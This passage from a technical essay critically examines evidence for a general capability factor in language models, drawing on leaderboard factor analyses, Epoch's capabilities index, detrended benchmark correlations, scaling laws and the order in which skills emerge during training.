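| With the bundle | 40, 50 | 40, 60 | 50, 50 | 50, 60 |

The two scores are uncorrelated among the four models without the bundle and among the four with it. Across all eight models the correlation is 0.8, because the models with the bundle score higher on both tests. Each extra point in mathematics goes with 0.8 points in instruction-following, so a forecaster relying on this trend would expect a 20-point gain in mathematics to come with a 16-point gain in instruction-following. But if a developer raised a model's mathematics score by adding only the mathematics half of the bundle, its instruction-following score would not change.

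The bundle has the same effect as good schooling in the earlier example. An analyst who knew which models had trained on the bundle could analyze those models separately from the rest, and the correlation would disappear within each group. Leaderboards rarely record training data in that detail, so researchers have to use cruder labels, such as who uploaded a model and what kind of tuning it had.

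### Four thousand models and six benchmarks

*AI Cartography* uses such labels for 4,287 models submitted to the Hugging Face leaderboard up to March 2025. The six benchmarks are MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA (expert-written graduate-level questions), MATH Level 5 (difficult school mathematics), BBH (a mix of hard reasoning tasks), IFEval (following instructions where compliance can be verified) and MuSR (soft reasoning, which means combining many pieces of information without strict logical rules).

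The researchers compared six possible structures for the scores and preferred one with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. In this structure, the probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ of benchmark $k$ correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\left(a_j\, g_i + c_j\, s_{ik} - b_j\right)$$

Here $g_i$ is the model's general level, $s_{ik}$ is its particular strength or weakness on that benchmark, and $b_j$ is the difficulty of the question. The numbers $a_j$ and $c_j$ set how much the answer depends on each factor, and the function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The benchmark factors are uncorrelated with the general factor by construction, so they contain only what the general level does not explain.

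The researchers fitted the structures to 400 random samples of questions, and this structure fitted significantly better than every simpler one each time. A more flexible structure, in which the benchmark factors can correlate, matched the correlations better but was worse at predicting held-back answers. The evidence is stronger for the general factor than for the benchmark factors. When the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the preferred structure fitted only somewhat worse, so a benchmark's name only partly indicates what its questions have in common.

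In a separate analysis, they divided the variance in the leaderboard's scores by source. Differences in average difficulty between the benchmarks explain 43%, but these don't distinguish one model from another. Contributor (roughly, the Hugging Face account) explains 8.6%, architecture (the base model's family and generation) 4.2%, and deployment type (features such as chat tuning, merging and quantisation) 1.9%. The rest comes from combinations of these sources or is unexplained. Contributor explained more than architecture whether the researchers used fine or coarse categories.

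That share reflects whatever goes with the uploader's account, such as the training data, computing budget and tuning method, and the researchers warn against interpreting it causally. Still, it suggests that training recipes, which the leaderboard records poorly, matter a good deal even among models with similar architectures.

The interaction between deployment type and benchmark accounts for 4.9% of the variance, more than twice the share of deployment type alone. Models of different types therefore differ more in which benchmarks they do well on than in how well they do overall.

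The researchers also measured how consistently scores rise with model size, using the index

$$R = \frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2 + \tau^2}$$

where $\beta$ is the average gain from a tenfold increase in the number of parameters and $\tau^2$ is the variance of that gain. For raw benchmark scores the index is 0.53. This means that the gain for a particular combination of benchmark, contributor, architecture and deployment type typically differs from the average gain by almost as much as the average gain itself. For the general factor the index is 0.97.

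The contrast is smaller than it looks, and according to the paper the two figures aren't directly interchangeable. In the first, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the gain across benchmarks, contributors and the other groupings, while in the second it is the variance across random samples of questions. A gain can stay almost the same when the questions change and still differ between contributors. With the general factor removed, model size makes much difference only to scores on MMLU-Pro, the knowledge benchmark. Larger models do better on the other five benchmarks mainly because their general level is higher.

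### Instruction-following and soft reasoning

The strongest sign of a trade-off in these data involves chat templates, the fixed layouts in which models receive conversations, with markers that separate the speakers. *AI Cartography* treats the use of a chat template as a sign of instruction tuning, and the leaderboard records whether each submission uses one. With size, contributor and other deployment labels held constant, submissions with a chat template are 1.82 higher on the IFEval factor and 1.03 lower on the MuSR factor, in the units of the fitted factors. *AI Cartography* suggests that the techniques that make models better at following instructions, which are very common, may impair soft reasoning.

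The IFEval result is much more reliable than the MuSR result (0.99 compared with 0.47, on the same index as before). These values imply that the estimate varies across samples of questions with a standard deviation of about 0.2 for IFEval and 1.1 for MuSR. If that variation is roughly normal, about one sample in six would give MuSR a positive sign. The MuSR factor is also hard to measure, with a test reliability of 0.29, compared with 0.68 for the IFEval factor. But models with pretraining only show the reverse pattern, and their MuSR result is more reliable. They are 0.86 lower on the IFEval factor and 0.70 higher on the MuSR factor, with reliabilities of 0.91 and 0.80.

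A benchmark factor measures performance relative to the model's general level, so a model can have a lower value on the factor without scoring lower on the benchmark. Submissions with a chat template probably do score lower on MuSR, because they are also slightly lower on the general factor, by 0.22, and the fitted equation therefore implies fewer correct answers to a typical MuSR question.

All these figures still compare different models. The submissions with and without a chat template come from different people, who started from different base models and used different data. People who tune models for conversation may give them little practice at soft reasoning, so the tuning itself might do no harm. To find out, researchers would have to test one base model before and after tuning.

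### How alike are siblings?

A published model may also have close variants that people outside the company never see. Before one release, Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform that compares models head to head, then released the best. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite this case and calculate how large a model's lead must be to rule out selection among hidden variants as the explanation. That threshold depends on how similar the variants are.

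They measure that similarity with a correlation between two models' scores on the same test. The correlation is high if a different sample of questions would tend to raise both scores or lower both. It is easy to mistake for a correlation between two skills.

The result depends heavily on the method, as five tuned versions of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B show on two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K. Pooling all the questions gives a correlation of 0.90 between versions, because most of the questions come from MMLU, where the correlation is 0.94. A leaderboard, however, averages the two benchmark scores, and the correlation for that average is only 0.46. GSM8K has fewer questions, so its score varies more by chance and contributes 91% of the variance in the average, and the versions correlate at only 0.40 on it. If whole subjects within MMLU vary instead of single questions, the correlation for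 the average rises to 0.92.

Yang and Chen also examined 12 families of related models on the Hugging Face leaderboard. The average correlation between the overall scores of two models in the same family ranged from 0.66 to 0.86 across families, compared with 0.50 for models from different providers. In Kim and colleagues' data, the correlation was 0.78 within a series of versions from one organisation and 0.48 between models with different bases. These figures confirm that models in a family aren't independent observations. They don't show whether a family's mathematics and reading improve together, because related models can get the same questions wrong however the two skills are related.

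Hidden siblings affect how we should read small improvements. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants and publishes the one with the highest score. On average, that score will exceed the variants' true level by about 2 standard errors if the scores are independent, 1.5 if they correlate at 0.46, and 0.6 if they correlate at 0.90. (A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score.) If the developer chose by the average of several tests, each test score will include some of this luck, which will look like a small general improvement. Even without hidden variants, leaderboard gaps are often too small to distinguish from chance. Yang and Chen tested 394 gaps between neighbouring models from different providers, and only three were statistically significant before any correction for selection.

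### Does the general factor survive?

A defender of the general factor can point out that it appears in samples of 591 and 2,415 models and in hundreds of random samples of questions, and that it is still related to model size in a regression that adjusts for contributor and deployment type. After those adjustments, a ranking of models by the general factor still correlates at 0.86 with the published ranking, although only one of the models in the published top 1% stays in the top 1%.

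The reply is convincing about the population of models. Near-copies or a few busy contributors alone probably could not have produced correlations this strong and stable. It is therefore reasonable to guess an unfamiliar open-weight model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the others.

It is less convincing about a single underlying ability. *AI Cartography* treated the submissions as separate cases when comparing the six structures, then adjusted for contributors in a regression that already assumed a general factor. That regression groups models by contributor and not by base model, so ten people who tune the same base model still count as ten sources. In human data, structures of this kind tend to exaggerate the general factor, and according to the paper, nobody has studied whether the same happens with language models. Contributor labels also can't capture training data that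 everyone uses. If every contributor had used the imaginary bundle on some models and not on others, mathematics and instruction-following would correlate within each contributor's models too.

The general factor is also hard to use as evidence about change within one model because it is strongly related to the number of parameters, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change. It therefore largely describes differences between base models, which also differ in release date and amount of training data.

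Among the descendants of one base model, the skills might still rise together, or each tuner might gain on one benchmark at the expense of another, as in the first of the two imaginary industries. Researchers could use the leaderboard's scores to help settle this by computing the correlations separately for each base model. That would hold the starting point fixed, but it would still compare many people's separate attempts at tuning rather than one developer's successive releases.

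## Frontier models from rival laboratories: one main dimension, several explanations

Frontier models are the most capable models of their time, and most come from a few companies that train their own base models, so near-copies are less of a problem than on the Hugging Face leaderboard. But the samples are far smaller, and they span years in which every company's models improved at almost everything.

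### What Epoch's correlations measure

Epoch AI's median rank correlation of 0.73 comes from 17 benchmarks in four categories: mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. Pairs from the same category have a median correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (Epoch's write-up reverses these two figures, but that contradicts its remark that correlations across categories are "nearly as high" as those within them.) A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

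Epoch required every pair of benchmarks to have at least five models in common, which is a very low minimum. With only five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median over 136 pairs is less noisy than any single pair's correlation, but it doesn't correct for testers' choices about which models to run.

A correlation of 0.73 also allows model rankings to differ considerably between benchmarks. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two models picked at random will rank in opposite orders on two such benchmarks about 23% of the time. This happens more often with models of similar overall ability and less often with models from different years.

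Epoch uses two benchmarks to illustrate its warning about wide ranges of release dates. The research organisation METR has estimated the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its results can more easily differ from those of other tests.

### One number for every model

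The agreement between benchmarks is Epoch's reason for giving each model a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$. The model's expected score is

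$$\sigma\big(a_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from whatever scores exist. It can therefore compare two models that share no benchmark, provided that other models link them. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it leaves out models with fewer than four scores. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports index values for 264 models.

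If one test has a difficulty of 130 and another 150, both with a slope of 0.1, a model with an index of 140 should score 73% on the easier test and 27% on the harder one. A model with an index of 150 should score 88% and 50%. Because expected scores rise with the index on each test, the model with the higher index should do better on every test, however many there are.

So if a developer's next release moves up the index, the curves predict a gain on every benchmark. But this prediction comes from the form of the equation, and Epoch can compute the index without checking it against the history of any one model family. A release can score lower than its predecessor on some benchmark and still move up the index if it improves enough on others.

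Epoch also computes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch would expect from a model with a general index of 160, but less well on other benchmarks. The indices can show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its overall level, but not whether mathematics has improved faster than other skills. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that this is because the method scales every domain to the same level as the general index.

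### A second component that looks like one company

Epoch AI looked for further dimensions with a principal component analysis of benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance, compared with the 90% that Krakauer found with five benchmarks. Epoch's longer and more varied list of tests probably explains much of the gap. The 12 benchmarks that make up most of the first component all have positive weights, between 0.19 and 0.30.

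Few models had scores on every test, so Epoch estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This method assumes that models with similar scores on some tests also have similar scores on the rest, which may strengthen the first component.

The second component is harder to name from its weights.

| Benchmarks with positive weights | Weight | Benchmarks with negative weights | Weight |
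|---|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | 0.42 | VideoMME | −0.35 |
| OSUniverse | 0.37 | VPCT | −0.28 |
| OSWorld | 0.35 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | −0.26 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | 0.33 | | |

The benchmarks on the left are agentic, meaning that a model must work through many steps in software or a game. VideoMME and VPCT test vision, and FrontierMath Tier 4 contains extremely hard mathematics problems. Epoch's analyst showed the component to a colleague, who said "it's Claude", and Epoch calls it "Claudiness". The five models with the highest values are all Claude models, from the June 2024 Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4o.

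Epoch compared the components with those from random data of the same shape. The first component was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest were consistent with noise.

If Claudiness is real, it is mainly a difference between two companies' model families. It also suggests that a company's profile can last through several releases, because Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 are both at the Claude end of the scale. A family that kept its profile while its general level rose would be improving at all its skills, from a different starting point than its rivals. However, the list of ten models doesn't show how any one skill changed between releases, and the estimated scores may exaggerate the similarity within a family. The models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models, so Epoch's method will sometimes have estimated a Claude model's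 missing scores from those of other Claude models.

### Deep or contingent

The same analysis offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and work on one does nothing for the others. Developers work on each of them because customers want models that can do many things.

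Good schools or a shared bundle of training data can make two unrelated skills correlate, so benchmark scores look nearly the same in both worlds. If all developers in the contingent world divide their effort among the skills in similar proportions, those that put in more effort will score higher on every test. But if a developer put all its extra effort into mathematics, every score would rise in the deep world, while only the mathematics score would rise in the contingent world.

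The Epoch essay suggests that AI has at times resembled each of them. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict fairly unfiltered web text and beat specialised systems at many language tasks. The essay treats Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. It also mentions that developers spend heavily on specialised training data, though they might do so even if such training greatly improved other skills too. The essay appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, whose posts give their authors' views and not necessarily Epoch's.

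Claudiness counts against a purely deep world, in which a developer couldn't give a model a distinctive profile. It is weaker evidence for a purely contingent world, because an intermediate case would produce it too. Suppose that each unit of work adds 2 points to the targeted skill and 1 point to every other skill. A company that puts ten units into coding gains 20 points in coding and 10 in mathematics, while a rival that puts ten units into mathematics gains 10 in coding and 20 in mathematics. The two companies end up with different profiles even though half of every gain carried over to the other skill.

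The author suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and testing whether it correlates with general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what counts as unusual. The well-known benchmarks are also a biased sample, because new ones tend to attract the most attention when the best models do badly on them.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, come close to running this test. They first analysed 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. They then gave ten models three tasks adapted from human psychological tests: Raven's matrices, in which the model completes a three-by-three grid of patterns; a search game that requires keeping track of which boxes are empty; and a card-sorting game whose rule changes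 without warning.

The average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as we would expect if general capability extends to unfamiliar tasks. The correlation was only 0.09 for the matrices presented as images, but this is weak evidence that general capability doesn't predict that skill. If the calculation included all ten models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so a fairly strong relation is still possible. The models also did worse with images than with text on all three tests, so vision may limit performance on the image matrices more than reasoning does. And Raven's matrices are among the best-known puzzles in psychology, so the models may have seen many of them in training.

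### Taking out the release date

Krakauer went further than Epoch in measuring how much of the common dimension comes from time. The full dataset covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models from seven organisations, released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the scores are missing, so the 90% figure for the first component was calculated from 19 models and five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval (short programming exercises), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA).

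Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date, then kept only how far each model scored above or below the line. The lines rose by 9 points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH, and release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. After this trend was removed, all ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.71. The first component's share of the variance fell to 77%.

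So steady progress over time cannot explain the whole positive manifold. Removing a linear trend leaves some of the progress in the data, because scores on several benchmarks follow S-shaped curves, but this remainder seems unlikely to have produced correlations as high as 0.71.

The 77% still doesn't isolate change within a lineage. A model's distance from the line measures how far ahead or behind it is for its date. A company with more money or better researchers may be ahead on every test, year after year, and a small, cheap model will be behind on all of them. For example, two companies might each publish one model a year. Each cell gives a mathematics score followed by a coding score.

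| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer company | 60, 70 | 70, 70 | 80, 70 |
| Poorer company | 40, 50 | 50, 50 | 60, 50 |

The raw correlation between the two skills is 0.77. Both companies gain 10 points a year in mathematics and none in coding. After an analyst subtracts this trend, the richer company is 10 points above the line on both tests every year and the poorer company is 10 points below. The correlation is then exactly 1, even though only mathematics has improved.

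Subtracting the common trend removes the growth that all lineages share, which is most of what the lineage claim is about, and leaves the lasting differences between companies. Subtracting each company's own average would do the reverse, but 19 models from several companies are too few for a precise answer.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analysed each on four benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

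| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall from 92% to specialisation. In 2023 companies all used larger networks and more data, and their models improved in step. Later the companies' methods diverged as they introduced reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering, tools such as code interpreters, and extra training on code. On this view time can't explain the fall, because the models within one period span only a few months.

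But the period with the 92% figure lasted 13 months, and the next one only six. MATH scores rose by 34 points a year, so 13 months is long enough for progress over time to raise the correlations considerably.

Correlations between tests also fall when models differ less in general ability. Suppose that each score is the sum of a general level and an unrelated part specific to the test. If tests correlate at 0.90, the general level has nine times the variance of the specific part. If the general levels of a later group of models are half as spread out and nothing else changes, the general variance falls to a quarter and the correlation falls to 2.25/3.25, or 0.69. That is close to the 0.73 that Krakauer found, though no model in this example has become more specialised. Good models bunching near the top of old tests could have this effect, and Krakauer's growth curve for MMLU levels off at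 94%.

The 64% figure for the last period cannot be used as evidence, because four unrelated tests taken by four models would typically give the first component a share of around 60% by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a significance test and treats the apparent second dimension as a suggestion that needs more data.

### Negative correlations that have to appear

Krakauer removed the first component from the five-benchmark data and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. Krakauer concludes that, beneath the general factor, gaining capability on one dimension means losing it on another, with knowledge trading off against code and school arithmetic against competition mathematics. If that were right, a developer who improved one skill might be weakening another, which would matter a good deal for the lineage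 claim.

However, a mean of about −0.24 follows from the procedure. The five weights are nearly equal, so removing the first component amounts to taking each model's five standardised scores and subtracting the average of the five. What remains then adds up to zero for every model. A sum that is always zero has no variance. With $K$ tests whose remainders have variance $s^2$ and average covariance $c$, this gives

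$$K s^2 + K(K-1)\,c = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{c}{s^2} = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

which is −0.25 for five tests. Data with a general factor and no trade-offs whatever would produce the same mean. A pupil's marks can't all be above that pupil's own average, and this doesn't show that learning history harms arithmetic.

The arithmetic determines the average correlation but not the individual ones, which range from −0.80 to 0.59. MATH and GPQA Diamond remain positively correlated, as do GSM8K and HumanEval, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond have a strong negative correlation. That negative correlation is similar in two separate periods, at −0.74 and −0.77, with seven models in each. This is some evidence that hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work form two groups.

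Krakauer's other evidence for stability is weaker. Four of the six pairs of benchmarks had the same sign in both periods. But only two of the 12 signs were positive, so at least four pairs had to match.

The significance test for a second component can't settle the matter either. Krakauer finds no sign of a second component, with a p-value of 1.0. Each of the five standardised tests contributes one unit of variance, and the first component accounts for 4.5 of the five units. The second component needed 1.48 units to be significant, but only about half a unit was left, so the test could not have detected a second component even if there was one.

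### Holding general ability constant another way

*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, 2026) uses a control that avoids the forced negative correlations. The researchers tested 45 open-weight models on 13 tasks with images of documents, such as transcribing a page, extracting names and translating. Across the models, pairs of tasks correlated at 0.66 on average. When the researchers controlled for each model's average score on the remaining tasks, the average correlation fell to 0.09, and they conclude that capabilities don't improve together.

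We can work out what this control would give if one general factor were the only link between tasks. If every pair correlates at $r$ and the control is the average of $m$ other tasks, the correlation that remains is

$$\frac{r}{1 + m r}$$

With $r = 0.66$ and 11 other tasks, a single general factor predicts a partial correlation of 0.08, which is almost exactly the observed 0.09. The prediction is slightly positive because an average of 11 tasks measures the general factor imperfectly. The result also depends on the choice of control. For Krakauer's five benchmarks, where the average correlation is about 0.875, a single factor would leave a partial correlation of +0.24 under this control and −0.25 under Krakauer's.

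The fall from 0.66 to 0.09 shows that general ability accounts for most of what the tasks have in common. It doesn't show that skill at each task develops independently, and because Gabburo and colleagues compared different models, it isn't evidence about how models improve.

Groups of similar tasks provide better evidence against a single factor. With general ability held constant, pairs of tasks of the same kind still correlated at 0.38, compared with 0.07 for other pairs, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Some specialised models are also extremely uneven. Nanonets-OCR-s, a small model for transcribing documents, scores 81.8 on text extraction, the second-best result among the 45 models, but 19.7 on extracting names. Another specialised model, dots.ocr, scores 75.6 and 0.3 on the same tasks. It answers every request in its own fixed format, so its low score reflects a failure to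 follow instructions as much as any inability to recognise names.

The study also gives an estimate of $h^2$, the term for the share of variance between families in the formula for a pooled correlation. Model family explains 85% of the variance in average scores, while the number of parameters explains 41%. The 85% is an overestimate, because many families have only one model in the sample, and a family's average fits its only model perfectly. If the 45 models form 22 families, as the study's table of the best model in each suggests, even random groups would explain nearly half the variance. Adjusting for this lowers the figure to about 71%, which is still large. Much of the correlation between tasks among these models could therefore come from differences between families. But the families consist largely of different sizes of one generation, so they offer little information about successive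 releases.

### When rival models change places

If a single scale captured all AI skills, a better model should be better at everything, apart from chance. Rank reversals between rival models count directly against this if the differences are large enough and the scoring is fair to both models.

The answer format alone can change which model scores higher. Among the 2025 models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested, xAI's Grok 4 Fast solved 69% of the text matrix puzzles when choosing from eight options, compared with 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5. When the models had to write out the answer, Grok fell to 55.5% and GPT-5 rose to 60.5%. With 200 puzzles, GPT-5's 5-point lead could be due to chance, but the loss of Grok's 15-point lead probably isn't.

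More recent models show larger reversals. Gabburo and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a commercial model, which came seventh overall. It ranked first in translation but 27th in converting a page to Markdown, a simple format for marking headings and tables. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 (27B), which ranked first overall, beat it by 17 points on that conversion but trailed it by 3 points in translation.

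Much of the 17-point gap may come from the scoring. A Qwen model wrote the reference answers, and the researchers estimate that Qwen models have a 16-point advantage on this task over other models of the same size. The comparison is fairer on the two tasks whose scoring doesn't depend on wording. Qwen3.6 leads by 16.6 points in locating parts of a page, where the estimated Qwen advantage is only 4.9 points. Gemini leads by 8.4 points in writing summaries that meet a stated constraint, such as a maximum length, even though Qwen models have a slight estimated advantage there.

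Gemini ran with a low reasoning setting, which may have lowered its performance on some tasks more than others. Even so, both results are hard to fit on one scale. Because the comparison includes only one model from each company, it can't show whether Google and Alibaba each improved at both tasks with every release or whether one of them got worse at a task.

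## One training recipe followed across sizes and checkpoints

Some developers of open-weight models publish enough for outsiders to follow a single training recipe, for example by comparing models of different sizes. The research group EleutherAI trained its Pythia models in sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all on the same 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. Because the data and method stay fixed, differences in skill come from size and chance. But each size is a separate network trained from scratch, so this is still a comparison between models, although closely related ones.

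The other way is to test many checkpoints of one training run. They share an architecture, parameter count and starting weights, but differ in how much training the model has had. This is the closest equivalent in AI to measuring one person repeatedly. However, the checkpoints may differ in more than the amount of training, because developers often change the mix of data partway through a run.

### Pooling families of different sizes

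A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. Most open families have only three to five sizes, too few to fit a reliable law for each family. In 2024, two groups of researchers addressed this problem by assuming that families have something in common.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, assumed that a few underlying capabilities determine all benchmark results, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into those capabilities. For a model $m$ in family $f$, trained with $C_m$ arithmetic operations,

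$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i^{\top} S_m$$

Here $S_m$ is a short list of capability values and $B_{i,m}$ is the model's result on benchmark $i$. The weights $\gamma_i$ are the same for every family, while $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ vary by family. With base-10 logarithms, ten times as much computation changes the result on benchmark $i$ by $\gamma_i^{\top}\theta_f$, so a family's gains on different benchmarks stay in the same proportions as it grows. If there were only one capability, those proportions would also be the same in every family, and each family would follow the cross-model trend. With three capabilities, each family has three rates of improvement, and a family trained mainly on code could improve mostly at programming.

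To test this, the researchers collected results for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first principal component captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three captured about 97%. Within families, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computation ($R^2$ above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit).

That is weaker support than it sounds when a family has few models. If three models are evenly spaced on the computation axis and each scores higher than the last, $R^2$ exceeds 0.9 unless one gain is more than 3.7 times the other. The first component can also rise steadily while scores on one benchmark stall.

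Ruan and colleagues also fitted their formulas to the 47 models trained with the least computation and predicted how the other 30 would do on further tasks. They published some predictions in advance, and these held up well when checked against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. But the predictions used the stronger models' own benchmark scores as inputs. The tests therefore support the population claim, that models with similar scores on standard benchmarks also do similarly on other tasks.

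Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, set themselves a task closer to the lineage claim, which was to predict a family's larger models from its smallest one. In their formula, the level of skill $k$ in family $i$ is

$$\theta_{ik} = \alpha_{ik} + \beta_{k1}\log s + \beta_{k2}\log t + \beta_{k3}\log s \,\log t$$

where $s$ is the number of parameters and $t$ the number of training tokens. Each family has its own starting level $\alpha_{ik}$ for each skill, but the $\beta$ values are the same for all families.

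The researchers used 30 families and 12 benchmarks. They left out all but the smallest model of one family, predicted the scores of the models they had left out, and repeated this for other families. The errors were similar to or lower than those of a version with a separate law for each benchmark. A few shared skills therefore predict scores as well as 12 separate ones. They are a useful summary, but this result doesn't show that they exist inside the models.

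The test also doesn't establish that families improve at the same rate. The researchers had to assume this because one model isn't enough to estimate a slope. With the two smallest models of a family, they could compare their formula with one that gave each family its own slope, and the results were much the same. But a line through two points is a poor basis for a forecast, so a shared slope can predict better even if families improve at different rates.

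Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so doubling a model's size takes as much computation as doubling its training text. In the formula of Ruan and colleagues, either doubling has the same effect on any given skill. Maia Polo and colleagues found that reasoning depends mainly on size, while common-sense and basic knowledge depends heavily on both size and the amount of text. By their estimates, a developer who trained a model of the same size on more text would improve its knowledge a good deal and its reasoning only a little, even though the two skills rise together across models that differ in both size and amount of training text.

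They also compared base models with the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which the chat-template results from the leaderboard could not do. Instruction-following improved in every family shown. Reasoning improved in some families and declined in others, so tuning for instructions doesn't have to harm it. (The paper is inconsistent here, because a figure caption describes the effect on reasoning as moderate and negative.)

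*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) continues this line of work. But all these formulas describe differences between finished models, and a researcher has to test a model during training to see it improve.

### The order in which skills arrive

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked performance on 91 simple tasks during the training of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models were OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 from the research institute Ai2, Amber and Crystal from the LLM360 project, and several sizes of Pythia. Of the tasks, 53 are elementary, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 are composites that chain such operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested about 20 checkpoints of each model from its first trillion tokens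 of training, or from all 300 billion for Pythia.

They defined a task's emergence time as the first checkpoint at which accuracy exceeds a fixed threshold:

$$t^*_\tau(m) = \min\{\,t : a_{\tau,m}(t) > \theta\,\}$$

where $a_{\tau,m}(t)$ is the accuracy of model $m$ on task $\tau$ after $t$ tokens. In the main analysis $\theta$ was 0.8, and tasks that never got there shared last place. The researchers then ranked the tasks by emergence time in each model and correlated the rankings for each pair of models.

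The correlations average 0.81 and range from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying comes first, followed by simple string operations and picking facts out of a passage, then logic and simple world knowledge, then multi-step arithmetic.

The paper describes nine models, which make 36 pairs, but reports 45 pairs. Its table of correlations includes a tenth model, Pythia-2.8B, which would bring the total to 45. This hardly matters, because without that model the mean correlation is 0.82 and the range is the same. The appendix also uses between 93 and 107 tasks per pair instead of 91.

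The 0.81 correlation compares two models across many tasks, while the correlations in benchmark tables compare two tests across many models. The 0.81 shows that models do well or poorly on the same tasks, but not that getting better at one task goes with getting better at another.

The agreement doesn't depend much on the threshold. It averages 0.86 with a threshold of 0.5, and 0.79 if accuracy has to stay above 0.8 for three checkpoints in a row. The second check is useful because some tasks have only five or ten questions, so a few lucky answers could make a skill appear to emerge early.

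The result is much weaker with relative thresholds, where a task emerges once accuracy reaches a set fraction of the model's own best accuracy on that task. The mean correlation is 0.53 when the threshold is half of the best accuracy and 0.50 when it is four-fifths. For OLMo-2 13B and Pythia-1.4B, the correlation falls from 0.72 with a fixed threshold of 0.5 to 0.09 with a relative threshold of one half.

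Liu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can pass a relative threshold early without being any good at the task. This objection is fair, because if a model never gets more than 4% of answers right, the moment when it first reaches 2% is mostly noise. But fixed thresholds mix the timing of a skill's growth with the level it finally reaches. Timing matters at least as much as final level for the lineage claim, and the models agree only moderately on timing.

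### Parts and wholes

If skills build on one another, a composite task should not emerge before its component operations. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its components, and in three it emerged before both. All three involve picking out a first letter, perhaps because a model can sometimes get one letter right without being able to produce the whole word.

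So a tester who took failure at a component as proof that a model couldn't do the combined task would have been wrong in 29% of cases. The true number of inversions could be higher, because the test counts ties as the expected order, and with about 20 checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens, two skills that emerge close together will often appear tied.

The researchers also tried to predict how accuracy on a composite task develops during training without using that task's own results. They measured the model's internal activity while it solved each task correctly, then estimated the composite task's accuracy curve from the curves of tasks with similar activity. Across 26 composite tasks, the squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. Predictions based only on elementary tasks captured fairly well when a composite skill would improve,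 but captured poorly how accurate the model would be. The squared correlations were usually somewhat lower than before, but the average error in accuracy increased in every model, for example from 7 to 21 percentage points in OLMo-2 7B.

### Some skills stand still while others rise

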